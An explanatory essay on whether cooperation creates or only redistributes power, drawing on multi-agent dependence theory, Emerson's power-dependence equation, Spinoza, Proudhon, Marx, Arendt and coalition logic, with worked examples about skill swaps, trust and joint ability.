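# Does cooperation multiply agents' power or only redistribute it?

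## What power, dependence and cooperation mean

By cooperating, people, organisations and computer programs can reach goals that none of them could reach alone. Philosophers, sociologists and computer scientists disagree about how this affects power. One position is that cooperation adds to the power in a society. Sichman (1998) assumed this in *DEPINT* when building a system of programs whose different skills let each achieve more with the others around. A second position is that cooperation only redistributes power. *Commoning the governance*, a review of research on shared resources, describes a similar mainstream understanding, that more power for some leads to less for others. A third position is that cooperation creates power but also concentrates it in a few hands. Castelfranchi (2015) argues in *Some Issues on Power Cognitive Foundation, Complex Dynamics, Social Functions* that power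 spontaneously and necessarily tends towards inequality.

Part of the disagreement is about words. The social psychologist Pratto (2020) says poor definitions are why much research on power has little to do with the reasons people care about it, such as its effect on how long and how well they live.

### Agents, goals and power-to

An agent is anything that has goals and acts to reach them. A bakery, its baker and the program that orders its flour are all agents. A goal is a state of the world that the agent tries to bring about, such as bread on the shelves by seven. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022) describes an agent by its beliefs, goals, resources, the actions it can perform, and its plans for combining those actions.

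A multi-agent system consists of several agents acting in a shared environment, where each can help or hinder the others. In city traffic, for example, a driver who leaves a gap helps another join the road, and a driver who stops across a junction blocks other drivers.

Power-to is an agent's ability to achieve a goal with its skills and resources in a given situation. A cyclist with a working bicycle has the power to get to work by nine, but she loses it if she has a flat tyre and no pump, even though her strength and knowledge of the route haven't changed. Power-to is therefore always relative to a particular goal and particular circumstances, and the notation in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* includes the agent, goal, action, context and time.

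The same paper gives each agent a "degree of ability" for a task, which is its probability of success. The agent has the power to do the task if this probability is above a high threshold and lacks the power if it is below a low one. Between the thresholds, it is uncertain whether the agent has the power. Counting powers can therefore miss large gains in ability. Suppose the thresholds are 0.9 and 0.2, and a tutor raises a student's chance of passing an exam from 0.3 to 0.8. The count of powers does not rise, because 0.8 is still in the uncertain range.

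In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, the political theorist Abizadeh (2025) holds that an agent's power is, at its core, the capacity to obtain what the agent might want. Having power is therefore different from merely causing things. If a man takes out his wallet to give alms and a thief robs him, his gesture helped to cause the robbery, but he exercised no power in bringing it about, because he did not want it.

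### Power-over and dependence

Power-over is an agent's ability to get others to act as it wants or to decide whether they reach their goals. For example, a manager who approves holidays decides whether an employee can go to a wedding in June. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces the classic definitions to the sociologist Max Weber and the political scientist Robert Dahl. Weber described power as carrying out one's will despite resistance, and Dahl measured A's power over B by how far A can make B do things B would not have chosen to do.

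Theorists disagree about how power-over and power-to are related. Some treat power-over as one kind of power-to, namely the ability to impose one's will, while others think the two concepts have little in common. *Conversation analysis and power*, an article on power in everyday talk, reports the political theorist Pansardi's argument that they are two aspects of one social power. The manager's case fits that argument fairly well, since her power over the employee's holiday is also her power to keep the office staffed in June.

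The term "power-over" implies neither praise nor blame for whoever has the power. Abizadeh points out that power-over may be welcome or beneficial to the people under it, and that its holder may not want it. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. Even if he refused to use it, he still had it, because he could have got his way if he had wished to.

One agent depends on another when it lacks the power to reach a goal and the other has that power. A householder who cannot mend a boiler depends on a plumber who can. This is true even if neither of them knows it, so a newcomer may depend on a neighbour whose skills nobody has mentioned. The dependent agent may lack a skill or only a tool. *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sichman and Demazeau, 2001) gives the example of an agent that needs to translate a word from English into Portuguese and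 knows a second agent who speaks both languages and owns a dictionary. The first agent can ask for the translation, which interrupts the second agent's work, or borrow the dictionary, which does not.

Dependence and power-over are the same relation seen from its two ends. The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, wrote this as an equation:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants something that A controls, and falls as B finds it easier to get the same thing elsewhere. In Emerson's example, a home builder who needs a loan depends heavily on a bank if the builder strongly wants the house and no other lender will advance the money. If a second bank opens across the street, the first loses power over the builder, although it has as much money as before. Emerson therefore regarded power as a property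 of the relation and thought it empty to call somebody powerful without saying over whom.

Relying on more helpers can also make an agent more dependent, if it needs all of them. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* distinguishes "OR-dependence", in which any one of several agents would do, from "AND-dependence", in which the agent needs every one. A builder who needs a loan from any one of five banks can try another if one refuses, but if the builder needs five signatures on a permit, each signatory can stop construction.

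### Exchange and strict cooperation

In ordinary speech, "cooperation" covers almost any case of agents helping one another. Dependence theory, an account of why agents need each other, divides these cases into exchange and strict cooperation. In exchange, agents with different goals each help the other in return for help with their own, as when two parents take turns minding each other's children. In strict cooperation, agents act together to reach a shared goal for which they need one another, as when two people carry a piano upstairs because both want it there.

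Sichman illustrates both exchange and strict cooperation with a research laboratory of five members. One works on telecommunications and another on signal processing. Each can write a paper in their own field without help, but has also agreed to review a paper in the other's field and lacks the expertise to do it. The obvious solution is to swap reviews, which is an exchange. A third researcher wants to write an article on the foundations of multi-agent systems and can write the text, but doesn't know the typesetting language LaTeX. A junior colleague wants the same article to exist and knows LaTeX, but has no plan for producing it. If the researcher writes the article and the colleague typesets it, they are cooperating strictly.

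Exchanging favours is riskier than strict cooperation. Once the telecommunications researcher has received a review, they have no stake of their own in returning the favour. In strict cooperation, an agent who abandons its partner also fails to reach its own goal. Sichman considers a shared goal the better basis for choosing a partner, because neither agent has to rely on the other to return a favour.

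The laboratory also has a case of one-sided dependence. The telecommunications and signal-processing researchers both know LaTeX, so either could typeset the article on multi-agent systems. The article's author depends on them, but they need nothing from the author. The junior colleague also knows LaTeX and, unlike the other two, has a motive to help, which makes the junior colleague the natural partner.

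### Constant-sum situations

A situation is constant-sum if the total stays the same whatever the agents do, so one party's gain is always another's loss. The more familiar name is "zero-sum", because gains and losses add up to zero. For example, if two people sharing an eight-slice cake go from four slices each to five and three, one gains a slice and the other loses one.

Now suppose the cake does not exist yet. Working separately, each person can bake a small cake of three slices. If they pool their flour and use the bigger oven, they get ten slices instead of six, and an even split gives each of them two more than baking alone. But a bigger cake does not guarantee that both gain. If one takes eight slices, the other gets two, which is one fewer than by baking alone. Once the cake is baked, dividing it is a constant-sum problem again.

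Even the first cake is constant-sum only if every slice is worth the same to both people. If one of them likes icing and the other likes sponge, they can trade pieces and both be happier, though the amount of cake stays the same. Whether the trade has created something depends on whether one counts cake or satisfaction, and much of the dispute about power similarly depends on what one counts.

### Three choices inside the question

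The question of whether cooperation multiplies power or only redistributes it leaves three choices open, and different choices can give different answers about the same event.

Power can be defined as an amount or as a rank. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh, 2023) finds both ideas in the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defines power as a person's means to obtain some future good, and everybody's means can grow at once. In the earlier *Elements of Law* (1640), he defines it as no more than the excess of one man's power over another's, and people cannot all increase their excess over one another at once. If power is a rank, the redistribution view is therefore true by definition.

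Emerson called the difference between two agents' powers over each other the "power advantage", and used the average of their dependences to measure how closely the relationship binds them. In an invented example, Ann has a power of 3 over Ben, and Ben has a power of 2 over Ann, so Ann's advantage is +1 and Ben's is −1. Years later they are business partners, and their powers are 6 and 5. The advantages are unchanged, but the average has risen from 2.5 to 5.5, and each can now do far more to the other. In Emerson's view, equal powers do not cancel out, so two people who mean everything to each other have much more power in their relationship than two casual friends do, even if both pairs are perfectly balanced.

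The political philosopher Iris Marion Young objected to treating power as a kind of stuff that individuals possess in larger or smaller quantities. She argued that power is a relation and exists only in action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Her objection is a serious problem for anyone who talks about the total amount of power in a society. It is less serious for someone who lists the goals each agent can reach, though they still have to decide whether reviewing a paper and building a hospital count as one goal each.

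Another choice is whether to measure power by goals reached or by control over others. The telecommunications researcher and the signal-processing researcher each have three goals: a paper to write, a review in the other's field, and a review of a paper on software engineering. Without help, each can reach one goal, so together they reach two of the six. After they swap reviews they reach four, and the last two stay out of reach because nobody in the laboratory knows software engineering. The swap doubles what the pair can do if we count goals, but it adds nothing if we count control, since each could already grant or refuse the other a review before the deal. Neither of them has learned a new skill, either. Researchers have since developed formal measures of power, which also depend on a choice of what to count.

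The remaining choice is the baseline for measuring any gain, meaning what each agent could achieve without the cooperation. In the baking case the baseline was three slices each. But suppose one of the two could have baked with a neighbour instead and got six slices. Her five slices are then two more than she would get baking alone, but one fewer than she would get from her best alternative. Emerson's definition of dependence supports using the best alternative as the baseline, because it includes whatever a person can get outside the relationship and the cost of getting it.

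It is less obvious whether the baseline should include help that others would give if asked. Abizadeh defines social power as the capacity to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others. If the signal-processing researcher would agree to a swap as soon as somebody proposed it, then by this definition the telecommunications researcher arguably already had the power to get the review done, and the swap merely used it. If the baseline is instead what each researcher could do alone, the swap created that power.

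The baseline must also specify what the other party would do without cooperation. Suppose a shopkeeper pays a gang not to smash the shop's windows. Both gain compared with the shopkeeper refusing and the gang smashing the windows, but the shopkeeper is worse off by the amount paid than if there were no gang.

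## The case that cooperation multiplies each agent's power

The most detailed argument that cooperation multiplies power comes from dependence theory, which Cristiano Castelfranchi, Rosaria Conte, Rino Falcone and colleagues at Italy's National Research Council have developed since the early 1990s. They wanted to explain why independent artificial intelligence programs, each with its own goals, would deal with one another. In *Foundations for Interaction* (1993), Castelfranchi, Cesta and colleagues argued that any explanation requires a theory of how agents depend on one another.

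On this view, every agent has more goals than it can reach alone, and other agents have some of the abilities it lacks. If agents use their abilities to help each other, each reaches more of its goals without having to learn anything new.

### Limited powers in a common world

The theory starts with agents who share a world. In *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, Falcone and Castelfranchi use "interference" to mean any effect, helpful or harmful, of one agent's actions on another's goals. For example, a farmer who drains a field may unintentionally dry out one neighbour's damp cellar and flood another's meadow.

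Helpful interference depends on luck, and agents with limited powers want something more dependable. Falcone and Castelfranchi write that such agents need "social powers", meaning access to some of the powers of others. Agents also compete for this access, as when two households want the same plumber on the same morning.

Falcone and Castelfranchi call dependence "objective" because it holds whether or not the agents know about it. They define it for a task, which combines an action with the goal it serves, such as translating a letter so that a customer can read it. An agent depends on another only for what it lacks the power to do, and the ability thresholds make this condition strict. With thresholds of 0.9 and 0.2, someone with an even chance of translating the letter correctly falls in the uncertain range between them and so does not count as lacking the power. By this definition, they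 do not depend on a professional whose chance is 0.99, even though hiring one would make a correct translation much more likely.

The same paper also gives a looser definition in prose, which covers an agent whose own means are merely "less convenient to use". Under the strict definition, cooperation lets an agent reach a goal it otherwise couldn't, but under the looser one it may only save the agent some work.

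A dependence network has an arrow from each agent to every agent it depends on. The network changes whenever an agent takes up a new goal, learns a skill, arrives or leaves. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, warns that a chain of arrows does not always mean the first agent depends on the last. If a restaurant depends on a baker for bread, and the baker depends on a teacher for piano lessons, the restaurant does not depend on the piano teacher. But if the baker cannot bake without a certain miller's flour, the restaurant depends on the miller too, perhaps without knowing it.

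### Knowing whom one needs

Objective dependence explains why two agents could gain by dealing with each other, but whether they do so depends on what they believe. Someone who overrates their own German will not look for a translator, and neither will someone who knows their German is poor but doesn't know that the neighbour speaks it. People also make the opposite mistakes, paying for help they don't need or relying on a helper who turns out to be incompetent.

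An exchange depends on what both agents believe. Falcone and Castelfranchi count an agent as a real candidate for negotiation only if it believes that it can do what the other needs and that it needs something in return. The agent looking for help must also know that this candidate exists. Many possible exchanges therefore never take place, even in a society where many agents have complementary skills.

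Falcone and Castelfranchi go further and say that an agent does not really have a power unless it knows it does, because otherwise it will never decide to use it. On this view, an agent can gain power by learning about its own abilities. An office worker who discovers that a familiar spreadsheet program can print address labels can do something new with the same computer and skills. Learning that other people would pay for the labels adds a social power.

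This is hard to reconcile with the claim that dependence holds whatever anyone believes. If not knowing about the labels means the office worker lacks the power to print them, then a colleague who needs labels does not depend on the office worker. The simplest fix is to distinguish having an ability from being in a position to use it. The colleague then depends on an ability the office worker already has, and knowing about the labels puts the worker in a position to use it.

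Castelfranchi (1997), in *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, argued that to model cooperation, researchers have to describe not only cognition, communication and agreement but also structures that emerge before anybody is aware of them. One such structure is the dependence network. When the agents start to talk, this network already determines which deals would succeed.

### Delegation and goal adoption

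An agent that knows whom it needs can delegate, which means leaving part of its plan to another agent and relying on the result. In the weakest form, the other agent does what it would have done anyway. For example, a driver who follows a snowplough over a mountain pass delegates clearing the road to the plough's driver, who may not know anyone is following. In stronger forms, the delegating agent influences the other by asking, ordering, persuading or offering something in return.

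Delegation by request works only if the other agent takes on the goal. Castelfranchi calls this goal adoption and defines it precisely. Agent X adopts agent Y's goal if X comes to have that goal because X believes that Y has it. In simplified notation:

Adopt(X, Y, p) = X has the goal p, for as long as X believes that Y has the goal p.

The condition about belief distinguishes adopting a goal from happening to share it. Suppose Ben is translating a contract for Ana and she tells him that the deal has fallen through. He stops if he was translating it only because she wanted it, but carries on if he wanted the translation for a book he is writing about contracts. Adopting a goal also requires some insight into another mind, since Ben has to work out what Ana wants before he can want it on her behalf.

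Castelfranchi lists three motives for adopting another agent's goal. One is altruism, which he thinks is rare. Another is private advantage, for which he quotes Adam Smith's remark that we expect our dinner from the butcher, brewer and baker because of their regard for their own interest. The butcher has to understand what the customer wants and work to provide it, but need not care about the customer. The third is a shared goal that two agents need each other to achieve, as in strict cooperation.

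The case for multiplication therefore doesn't rely on people being kind, because in an exchange each agent adopts the other's goal on condition that the other does the same. Castelfranchi finds it remarkable that self-governing agents can adopt goals from outside in this way. They put their skills and resources at another's disposal and, in Castelfranchi's words, "spend their powers" on the other's goal. This suggests a difficulty for the argument, because whatever Ben uses for Ana's contract he cannot use for anything else.

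### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana can program but not translate, and Ben can translate but not program. Each wants a program for their business and a translation of their brochure. Working alone, Ana gets only her program and Ben gets only his translation. If Ana writes both programs and Ben translates both brochures, each achieves two goals instead of one, without learning a new skill.

Whether either of them has become more powerful depends on whether a partner's help counts as part of an agent's power. Falcone and Castelfranchi define an agent's power by its internal and external resources together, and *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a summary of Conte and Castelfranchi's work from 1995, notes that agents can treat other agents as resources. On this view, a willing Ben adds to Ana's power much as a good translation machine would. On a narrower view, in which power covers only Ana's own abilities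 and possessions, her power has not changed.

The example also assumes that Ana and Ben each have time for two jobs. Suppose each has time for only one. Working alone, Ana writes her own program and Ben translates his own brochure, so they reach two goals. If they swap, Ana writes Ben's program and Ben translates Ana's brochure, and they still reach two goals. Their powers have only circulated, meaning that each has used an existing ability for the other and no new ability has arisen.

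The swap may still be worth making. Suppose Ana rates her program 3 out of 10 and her translation 8, while Ben rates his program 7 and his translation 4. Without the swap, Ana gets her program, worth 3 to her, and Ben gets his translation, worth 4 to him. With it, Ana gets her translation, worth 8, and Ben gets his program, worth 7. Each is better off on their own scale, so Ana's points need not be worth as much as Ben's. Circulation is therefore not necessarily constant-sum in value, even where it is constant in the number of goals. If Ben's preferences were reversed, he would be giving up a 7 for a 4, and he would refuse.

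Ana has also gained a choice. Before she met Ben she could have a program, and now she can have either a program or a translation, whichever matters more that week. Ben has gained a similar choice. If we consider each goal separately, the number they could reach has grown from two to four, but they can still reach only two together. Someone who thinks cooperation multiplies power and someone who thinks it only redistributes power could agree on every fact about Ana and Ben and differ only in which of these they count.

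Agents can get around the limit on jobs when one product serves several people. If Ana and Ben both want the same invoice-sorting program, Ana can write it once and give Ben a copy. If they also want the same brochure translated, Ben can translate it and share the translation, so they reach all four goals with one job each. The circulation argument assumes that each job serves one person, which is true of a haircut but often false of software, recipes and discoveries.

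### What the gain depends on

If each job serves only one goal, a group cannot reach more goals than the number of jobs its members can do, so exchange can add goals only by using time that would otherwise be wasted. In the two-job version, Ana working alone has time to write a second program that she doesn't need, and the swap gives her a use for it. In the one-job version there is no idle time, so exchange cannot add goals.

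Falcone and Castelfranchi account for competition over partners when they measure an agent's potential for negotiation. They divide what each possible partner contributes by one plus the number of rival requests that partner faces. Suppose two translators, Ben and Carla, each need a program from Ana. Ben has no other requests, so he contributes at most 1 to her potential. Carla has three, so she contributes at most 1/4. Ana's potential is therefore at most 1.25, whereas simply counting the translators would give 2.

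The same correction applies to a whole society. If ten people could each make a deal with Ben for a translation, each of them individually has access to his power. But if Ben has time for only two translations, adding up everyone's access would count eight more than he can deliver.

Spare time helps only if the agents' abilities differ. If Ana and Ben could both program but not translate, swapping work would get neither of them a translation. A difference in speed can be enough, though. Suppose each wants a program and a translated brochure, and both can do both jobs. Ana takes two hours to write a program and six to translate a brochure, while Ben takes six and two. Working alone, each needs eight hours. If Ana writes both programs and Ben does both translations, each needs four. On the strict definition, neither depends on the other, because neither lacks a power, yet the swap saves them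 eight hours in total. If each has only four hours free, they can reach all four goals only by swapping.

For two agents to trade, their needs have to match as well as their abilities. Falcone and Castelfranchi identify the agents who could help Ana and the agents who need her help, and her possible partners in an exchange are those who belong to both groups. A translator who has no use for a program isn't one of them. A longer chain of exchanges sometimes solves the problem. Ana could write a program for Ben, who translates for a designer, who draws a logo for Ana. All three gain, although no two of them could have made a deal, but Ana's logo now depends on Ben keeping his promise to the designer.

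So Ana and Ben must trust each other as well as need each other, and Falcone and Castelfranchi say that without trust there will be no exchange. In their analysis, anyone who believes that they depend on Ben already trusts his ability to help, but may still doubt that he will. This doubt matters in an exchange because Ben has no interest of his own in Ana's brochure. He is motivated by his need for a program and his belief that Ana can write one and intends to do so.

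The damage from broken trust depends on how much spare capacity there is. Suppose Ana keeps her side of the bargain, but Ben breaks his and works only on his own brochure.

| | Ana's goals reached | Ben's goals reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time for two jobs each** | | | |
| Working alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both keep the bargain | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben cheats | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Time for one job each** | | | |
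| Working alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both keep the bargain | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben cheats | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When there is time for two jobs and Ben cheats, Ana loses an evening's work but still has her own program. Ben gains only free time, and they miss a goal they could have reached. When there is time for only one job, Ana ends up with nothing and Ben gets both of the things he wanted. The total is the same as if they had never met, so cheating in that case only redistributes, and Ana has good reason to be much more careful about whom she deals with.

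Falcone and Castelfranchi treat willingness like ability, as a degree between 0 and 1 that has to be above a threshold. Suppose both thresholds are 0.9 and Ben scores 0.92 on each, so he counts as trustworthy. If willingness and success are independent, the chance that he both tries and succeeds is 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85. That would be too low to count as one of Ana's own powers, so the power she borrows from a trustworthy helper can fall short of the standard for a power of her own. Being trusted is also valuable in itself, and Falcone and Castelfranchi call the resulting advantage trust capital.

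Finally, the agents must have enough time to coordinate. Suppose Ana and Ben each have ten free hours and each job takes four. Two jobs leave each of them two hours to find each other, explain what they want and check the results. If this takes three hours each, neither has time for a second job, and a swap again reaches no more goals than working alone. In larger groups, the search alone can take too long. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so checking every pair for possible swaps soon takes more time than the swaps would save.

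Some cooperation needs very little coordination. Castelfranchi points out that agents may contribute to a plan that none of them has in mind, or play a part in a self-organising pattern. Pedestrians who keep taking the same route across a field wear a path that everyone can use, without planning it together. Coordination is harder to avoid when agents want a joint power, which is one that the group has but no member has alone.

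### Dependence made on purpose

All of these calculations take the agents' needs as given. Falcone and Castelfranchi also describe how one agent can make another depend on it. The first agent can take away one of the second's skills or resources, or convince the second that it has lost one. It can also create a desire that the second cannot satisfy alone, or make its own competitors look less capable or less willing than they are.

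Such tactics can make a loss look like a gain. Suppose Ana owns a machine that would have translated her brochure well, and Ben secretly breaks it. He then offers to translate the brochure if she writes him a program. After the sabotage, Ana can reach only one of her two goals alone, so the exchange seems to help her reach a second. But she could have reached both before the sabotage, without writing an extra program for Ben. A fair measure of the gain has to start from what Ana could do before Ben interfered.

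New desires are harder to judge. If Ben persuades Ana that her business needs a brochure in Latin, and then translates one for her, she has reached one more goal, but it is far from obvious that she is better off. But Castelfranchi observes that agents form new goals when they become aware of their dependence network, and someone who discovers that a neighbour can translate may reasonably start to think about customers abroad. Counting the goals reached does not separate this case from the Latin brochure.

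### Borrowed power and autonomy

A more basic objection is that Ana has only borrowed Ben's power. If he falls ill, moves away, finds a better customer or falls out with her, she can no longer get translations. She keeps her ability to program wherever she works. It seems misleading to say that Ana's power has doubled when half of it depends on Ben's continued help.

In a 2004 paper, Castelfranchi and Falcone treat autonomy as relative to a particular other agent, resource and goal, rather than as a single quantity that cooperation uses up. An agent that isn't autonomous from another for a given resource and goal depends on that other agent for them. Joining a group or organisation limits an agent's autonomy in some respects, but it can also give the agent powers and resources, and even make it more autonomous. Someone who joins a car-sharing club, for instance, has to follow the club's rules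 and book in advance, but no longer has to ask their brother for a lift.

On this account, Ana had no autonomy in translation to lose. She could not translate before she met Ben, so she already depended on someone who could, though nobody was helping her. She also keeps what Castelfranchi considers the deepest form of autonomy, having goals of one's own, because she decided that she wanted the translation Ben carries out.

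Castelfranchi also weakens the contrast between borrowed powers and an agent's own. He notes that any action relies on some outside process or agent to succeed. Ana cannot program during a power cut, so even her own ability to program depends on something outside her. She can rely on the electricity company much more than on Ben, who might take offence, but that is a difference of degree.

Ana's protection depends largely on whether she has alternatives. Suppose three translators each have an independent 0.85 chance of delivering. If any one of them would do (OR-dependence) and she has time to try them in turn, the chance that at least one delivers is 1 − 0.15³, or more than 0.99. That is above the 0.9 threshold, which no single translator reaches. If she needs all three, each for a different language (AND-dependence), her chance is 0.85³, or about 0.61. Borrowed power can therefore be more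 dependable than any one lender, or much less so. The OR-dependence figure is too optimistic if the same event could stop all three, such as a price rise that Ana cannot afford.

The reply about autonomy works best if Ana could go back to where she started. Then, if Ben leaves, she has her program and cannot translate, just as before they met. But people rearrange their lives around help that they expect to continue. If she has sold her translation machine or let her school German fade, she has lost a power. And if she has taken on German customers, she has contracts that she cannot fulfil without him.

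## What a group can do that none of its members can

When Ben translates for Ana, she gets the use of a skill he already had. A stronger claim is that people acting together create joint powers that none of them had before, which Castelfranchi calls "co-power". This is hard to explain if cooperation only redistributes power, because a power that nobody had could not have been transferred.

### From Spinoza to Arendt

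The Dutch philosopher Spinoza argued in *Political Treatise*, unfinished at his death in 1677, that people have exactly as much natural right as they have power. Two people who join forces can do more together than either can alone, so together they also have more right over nature. This claim is weak by itself, because it would be true even if their powers only added up, as when two people with ten apples each have twenty between them. Spinoza also makes the stronger claim that a community can keep itself safe from everybody else, while a person living outside any society cannot, because that person has to sleep, often falls ill and eventually grows old. Even two people can take turns keeping watch, and since neither could guard a camp every night alone, the power to do so belongs to the pair.

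The French anarchist Proudhon gave a more dramatic example in *What is Property?* (1840). Two hundred soldiers set the Luxor obelisk, an Egyptian monument now in Paris, on its base in a few hours. Proudhon asked whether one man could have done it in two hundred days, although the wage bill would have been the same. He also imagined a thousand men working for twenty days. Their wages would equal one man's pay for about fifty-five years, but one man could not do their work in a million centuries. Proudhon called the difference "collective force" and complained that employers never pay for it.

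Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), compared cooperating workers to a cavalry squadron, whose power to attack differs from the sum of what its riders could do separately. When many hands lift a heavy weight or turn a winch, he wrote, the result is "the creation of a new power, namely, the collective power of masses". He thought isolated workers could achieve the same effect only very slowly or on a tiny scale, if at all.

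In one of Marx's examples, a group lifts a weight too heavy for any one person, which is clearly a joint power. In another, a dozen masons stand in a row and pass stones up a ladder. Each could have carried stones up alone, so the row only gets the job done sooner. Saving time can become a new power when there is a deadline, as in Marx's example of the harvest. If a field needs 600 hours of work and the rain will come in three days, one person working twelve hours a day can put in only 36 hours, and most of the crop rots. Twenty people can put in 720 hours and save it.

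The philosopher Arendt (1969), in *On violence*, went further than Marx and reserved the word "power" for groups. She defined power as the human ability to act in concert, and held that an individual has only strength. A politician is "in power" because a number of people have empowered that politician to act in their name, and the power is gone if they stop doing so. Arendt used this to explain revolutions. Governments always have far better weapons than the people they rule, she argued, but the weapons help only as long as soldiers and police are willing to use them. She had written in an earlier book, *The Human Condition*, that when people have been acting together, their power vanishes "the moment they disperse" (quoted in Markell 2011, *Power, Arrest, Dispersal*).

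If only groups can have power, then all power comes from people acting together, so cooperation creates power by definition. Hobbes's definition of power as a rank likewise makes the redistribution view true by definition. Neither definition settles whether cooperation increases power-to or only redistributes it, and individuals plainly have power-to as well.

Arendt also wrote, in an essay for The New York Review of Books, that the capacity to act lets people get together and reach for goals that would otherwise never enter their minds. This point doesn't depend on her definition. A villager acting alone, for example, would not plan a railway. A list of people's existing goals will therefore leave out some of what a group makes possible, though it is hard to say how to count goals that nobody has thought of yet.

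She also describes university students who had voted for normal teaching and then watched as a few protesters broke up their lectures. The majority, she says, refused to use its power. This fits awkwardly with the idea that power appears only when people act together, because she says these students had power even though they had not acted. If a group can have a power that it doesn't use, we need a way to tell which powers it has.

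### What a coalition can guarantee

The logician Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, provided one. In his "coalition logic", a coalition is any set of agents, from a single agent to everybody. All the agents choose their actions, and the choices together determine the outcome. Pauly pointed out that it is no use studying each agent in isolation, because what one agent's action brings about depends on what the others do at the same time. He therefore defined a coalition's power by what it can guarantee:

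C can force X = the members of C have a joint action that leads to X, whatever everyone else does.

This test is demanding. A member of parliament who usually gets her way because her colleagues like her cannot force an outcome in this sense, since they might change their minds.

*Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) applies the definition to a game called matching pennies. Two players each put down a coin at the same time, showing heads or tails. Neither player alone can guarantee a match, and neither can guarantee a mismatch, but together they can guarantee either outcome. Acting together gives them no extra strength or coins, so their joint power comes entirely from coordinating their choices.

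Wang says each single player has "full inability", meaning that the player can neither bring something about nor prevent it. For example, on a council of five that decides by majority, one member alone can neither pass a bill nor block it. If the council needed a unanimous vote, that member still couldn't pass a bill alone but could block one.

Coalition logic includes a rule called superadditivity. If two coalitions share no members, and one can force X while the other can force Y, then together they can force both at once. For example, if one neighbour can open a gate and another can start a tractor, together they can ensure that the gate is open and the tractor is running. Superadditivity only combines what the coalitions could already do. But a combined coalition can have more power than follows from the separate abilities of its parts, as Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini note in *Strategic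 Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, and this extra power is joint power.

Imagine that a fallen tree blocks a road and it takes three people to lift it. Four neighbours live nearby. Any three of them can clear the road, but one or two can do nothing about the tree. Superadditivity only guarantees that a group can do at least what its separate parts can do, so it doesn't explain the power that three neighbours have together.

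Superadditivity also limits what groups can do. If a coalition can force X, the remaining agents cannot force the opposite. Wang proves this by contradiction. If both sides could get their way, superadditivity would let everybody together force an outcome in which X was both true and false, which is impossible. So if the fourth neighbour can stop the other three by sitting on the trunk, those three do not have the power to clear the road without her help or permission.

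This limit matters more for votes than for trees. On the council of five, any three members who agree can pass or defeat a bill, so the other two can guarantee neither. The agreement also takes away the influence those two had. If all five vote independently by tossing a coin, a given member decides the result whenever the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 cases out of 16. Once three members agree to vote as one, the votes of the other two never decide anything. By contrast, when three neighbours lift a tree, the fourth can use the road too.

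Spinoza noticed both effects. The more people unite, the more right they have together, but each person has less right the more powerful the others are together. A citizen is protected from robbers, for example, but can no longer ignore the law.

Coalition logic assumes that separate groups can always combine their actions. Li and Ju (2024) argue in *A minimal coalition logic* that this assumption is too strong. Two cooks may each be able to roast a chicken in a shared kitchen, but they cannot both do it at six o'clock if there is only one small oven.

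The mathematics also has a gap. Pauly listed the conditions that a pattern of group powers has to meet, including superadditivity, and concluded that any pattern meeting them belongs to some possible game. Goranko and colleagues found exceptions among patterns with infinitely many outcomes. In one of them, a lone player can ensure that the outcome is in any chosen infinite set of whole numbers, such as the even numbers, but cannot do this for any finite set. No game has this pattern, because each move by a lone player leads to one particular number. The problem does not affect examples as small as the tree or the council.

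A more serious difficulty for the question of whether cooperation creates power is that in coalition logic every possible coalition has its powers from the start. Three strangers who live near the tree already have the power to lift it, even if they never meet. On this account, getting together creates no new power, whereas for Arendt power appears when people get together.

Hawke's *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* helps to explain the disagreement. Coalition logic, he observes, seems to rely on perfectly reliable communication between the members of a group, and so avoids the problem of how they coordinate. Suppose two people each choose heads or tails and want their choices to match. They succeed half the time if they can't talk and choose at random, and every time if they can talk. Coalition logic gives them the same power in both cases.

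It seems better to say that the strangers have an opportunity, which becomes a power when they can find each other and agree on a plan. Being unable to communicate takes away a power, much as the cyclist's flat tyre did. So a telephone, a shared language or a good organiser can create joint powers without making any individual stronger. Marx made a similar point about direction when he wrote that an orchestra needs a conductor but a violinist playing alone does not.

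### When members will use a joint power

Even people who could easily coordinate may not want to. In the usual version of matching pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so they have no reason to use their joint power.

Grossi and Turrini, in *Dependence Theory via Game Theory* (2010), connected the powers of groups to dependence theory. They started from the prisoner's dilemma, a game with two players, here named Dora and Emil. Each does better by refusing to help, whatever the other does, but both do better if both help than if both refuse. Each cell gives Dora's payoff first, then Emil's.

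| | Emil helps | Emil refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Dora helps** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Dora refuses** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

By refusing, each can guarantee a payoff of 1, and neither can guarantee more alone. Together they can guarantee 2 each.

Grossi and Turrini treat dependence as needing a favour. Dora depends on Emil for an outcome if his action in that outcome is the best he could do for her. When both help, each depends on the other. When only Emil helps, Dora depends on him but he gets nothing from her. When both refuse, each does what is best for themselves, and neither depends on the other.

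An outcome is reciprocal if the favours run in closed circles, so that everyone who does a favour also receives one. The circle can have many members, and a player who does what is best for themselves counts as a circle of one. An equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only their own action. By the paper's first theorem, an outcome is reciprocal exactly when it would be an equilibrium after the players had swapped control of their actions in some way. For example, if Dora could choose Emil's action and Emil could choose Dora's, each would choose "help", because being helped is best for the one choosing.

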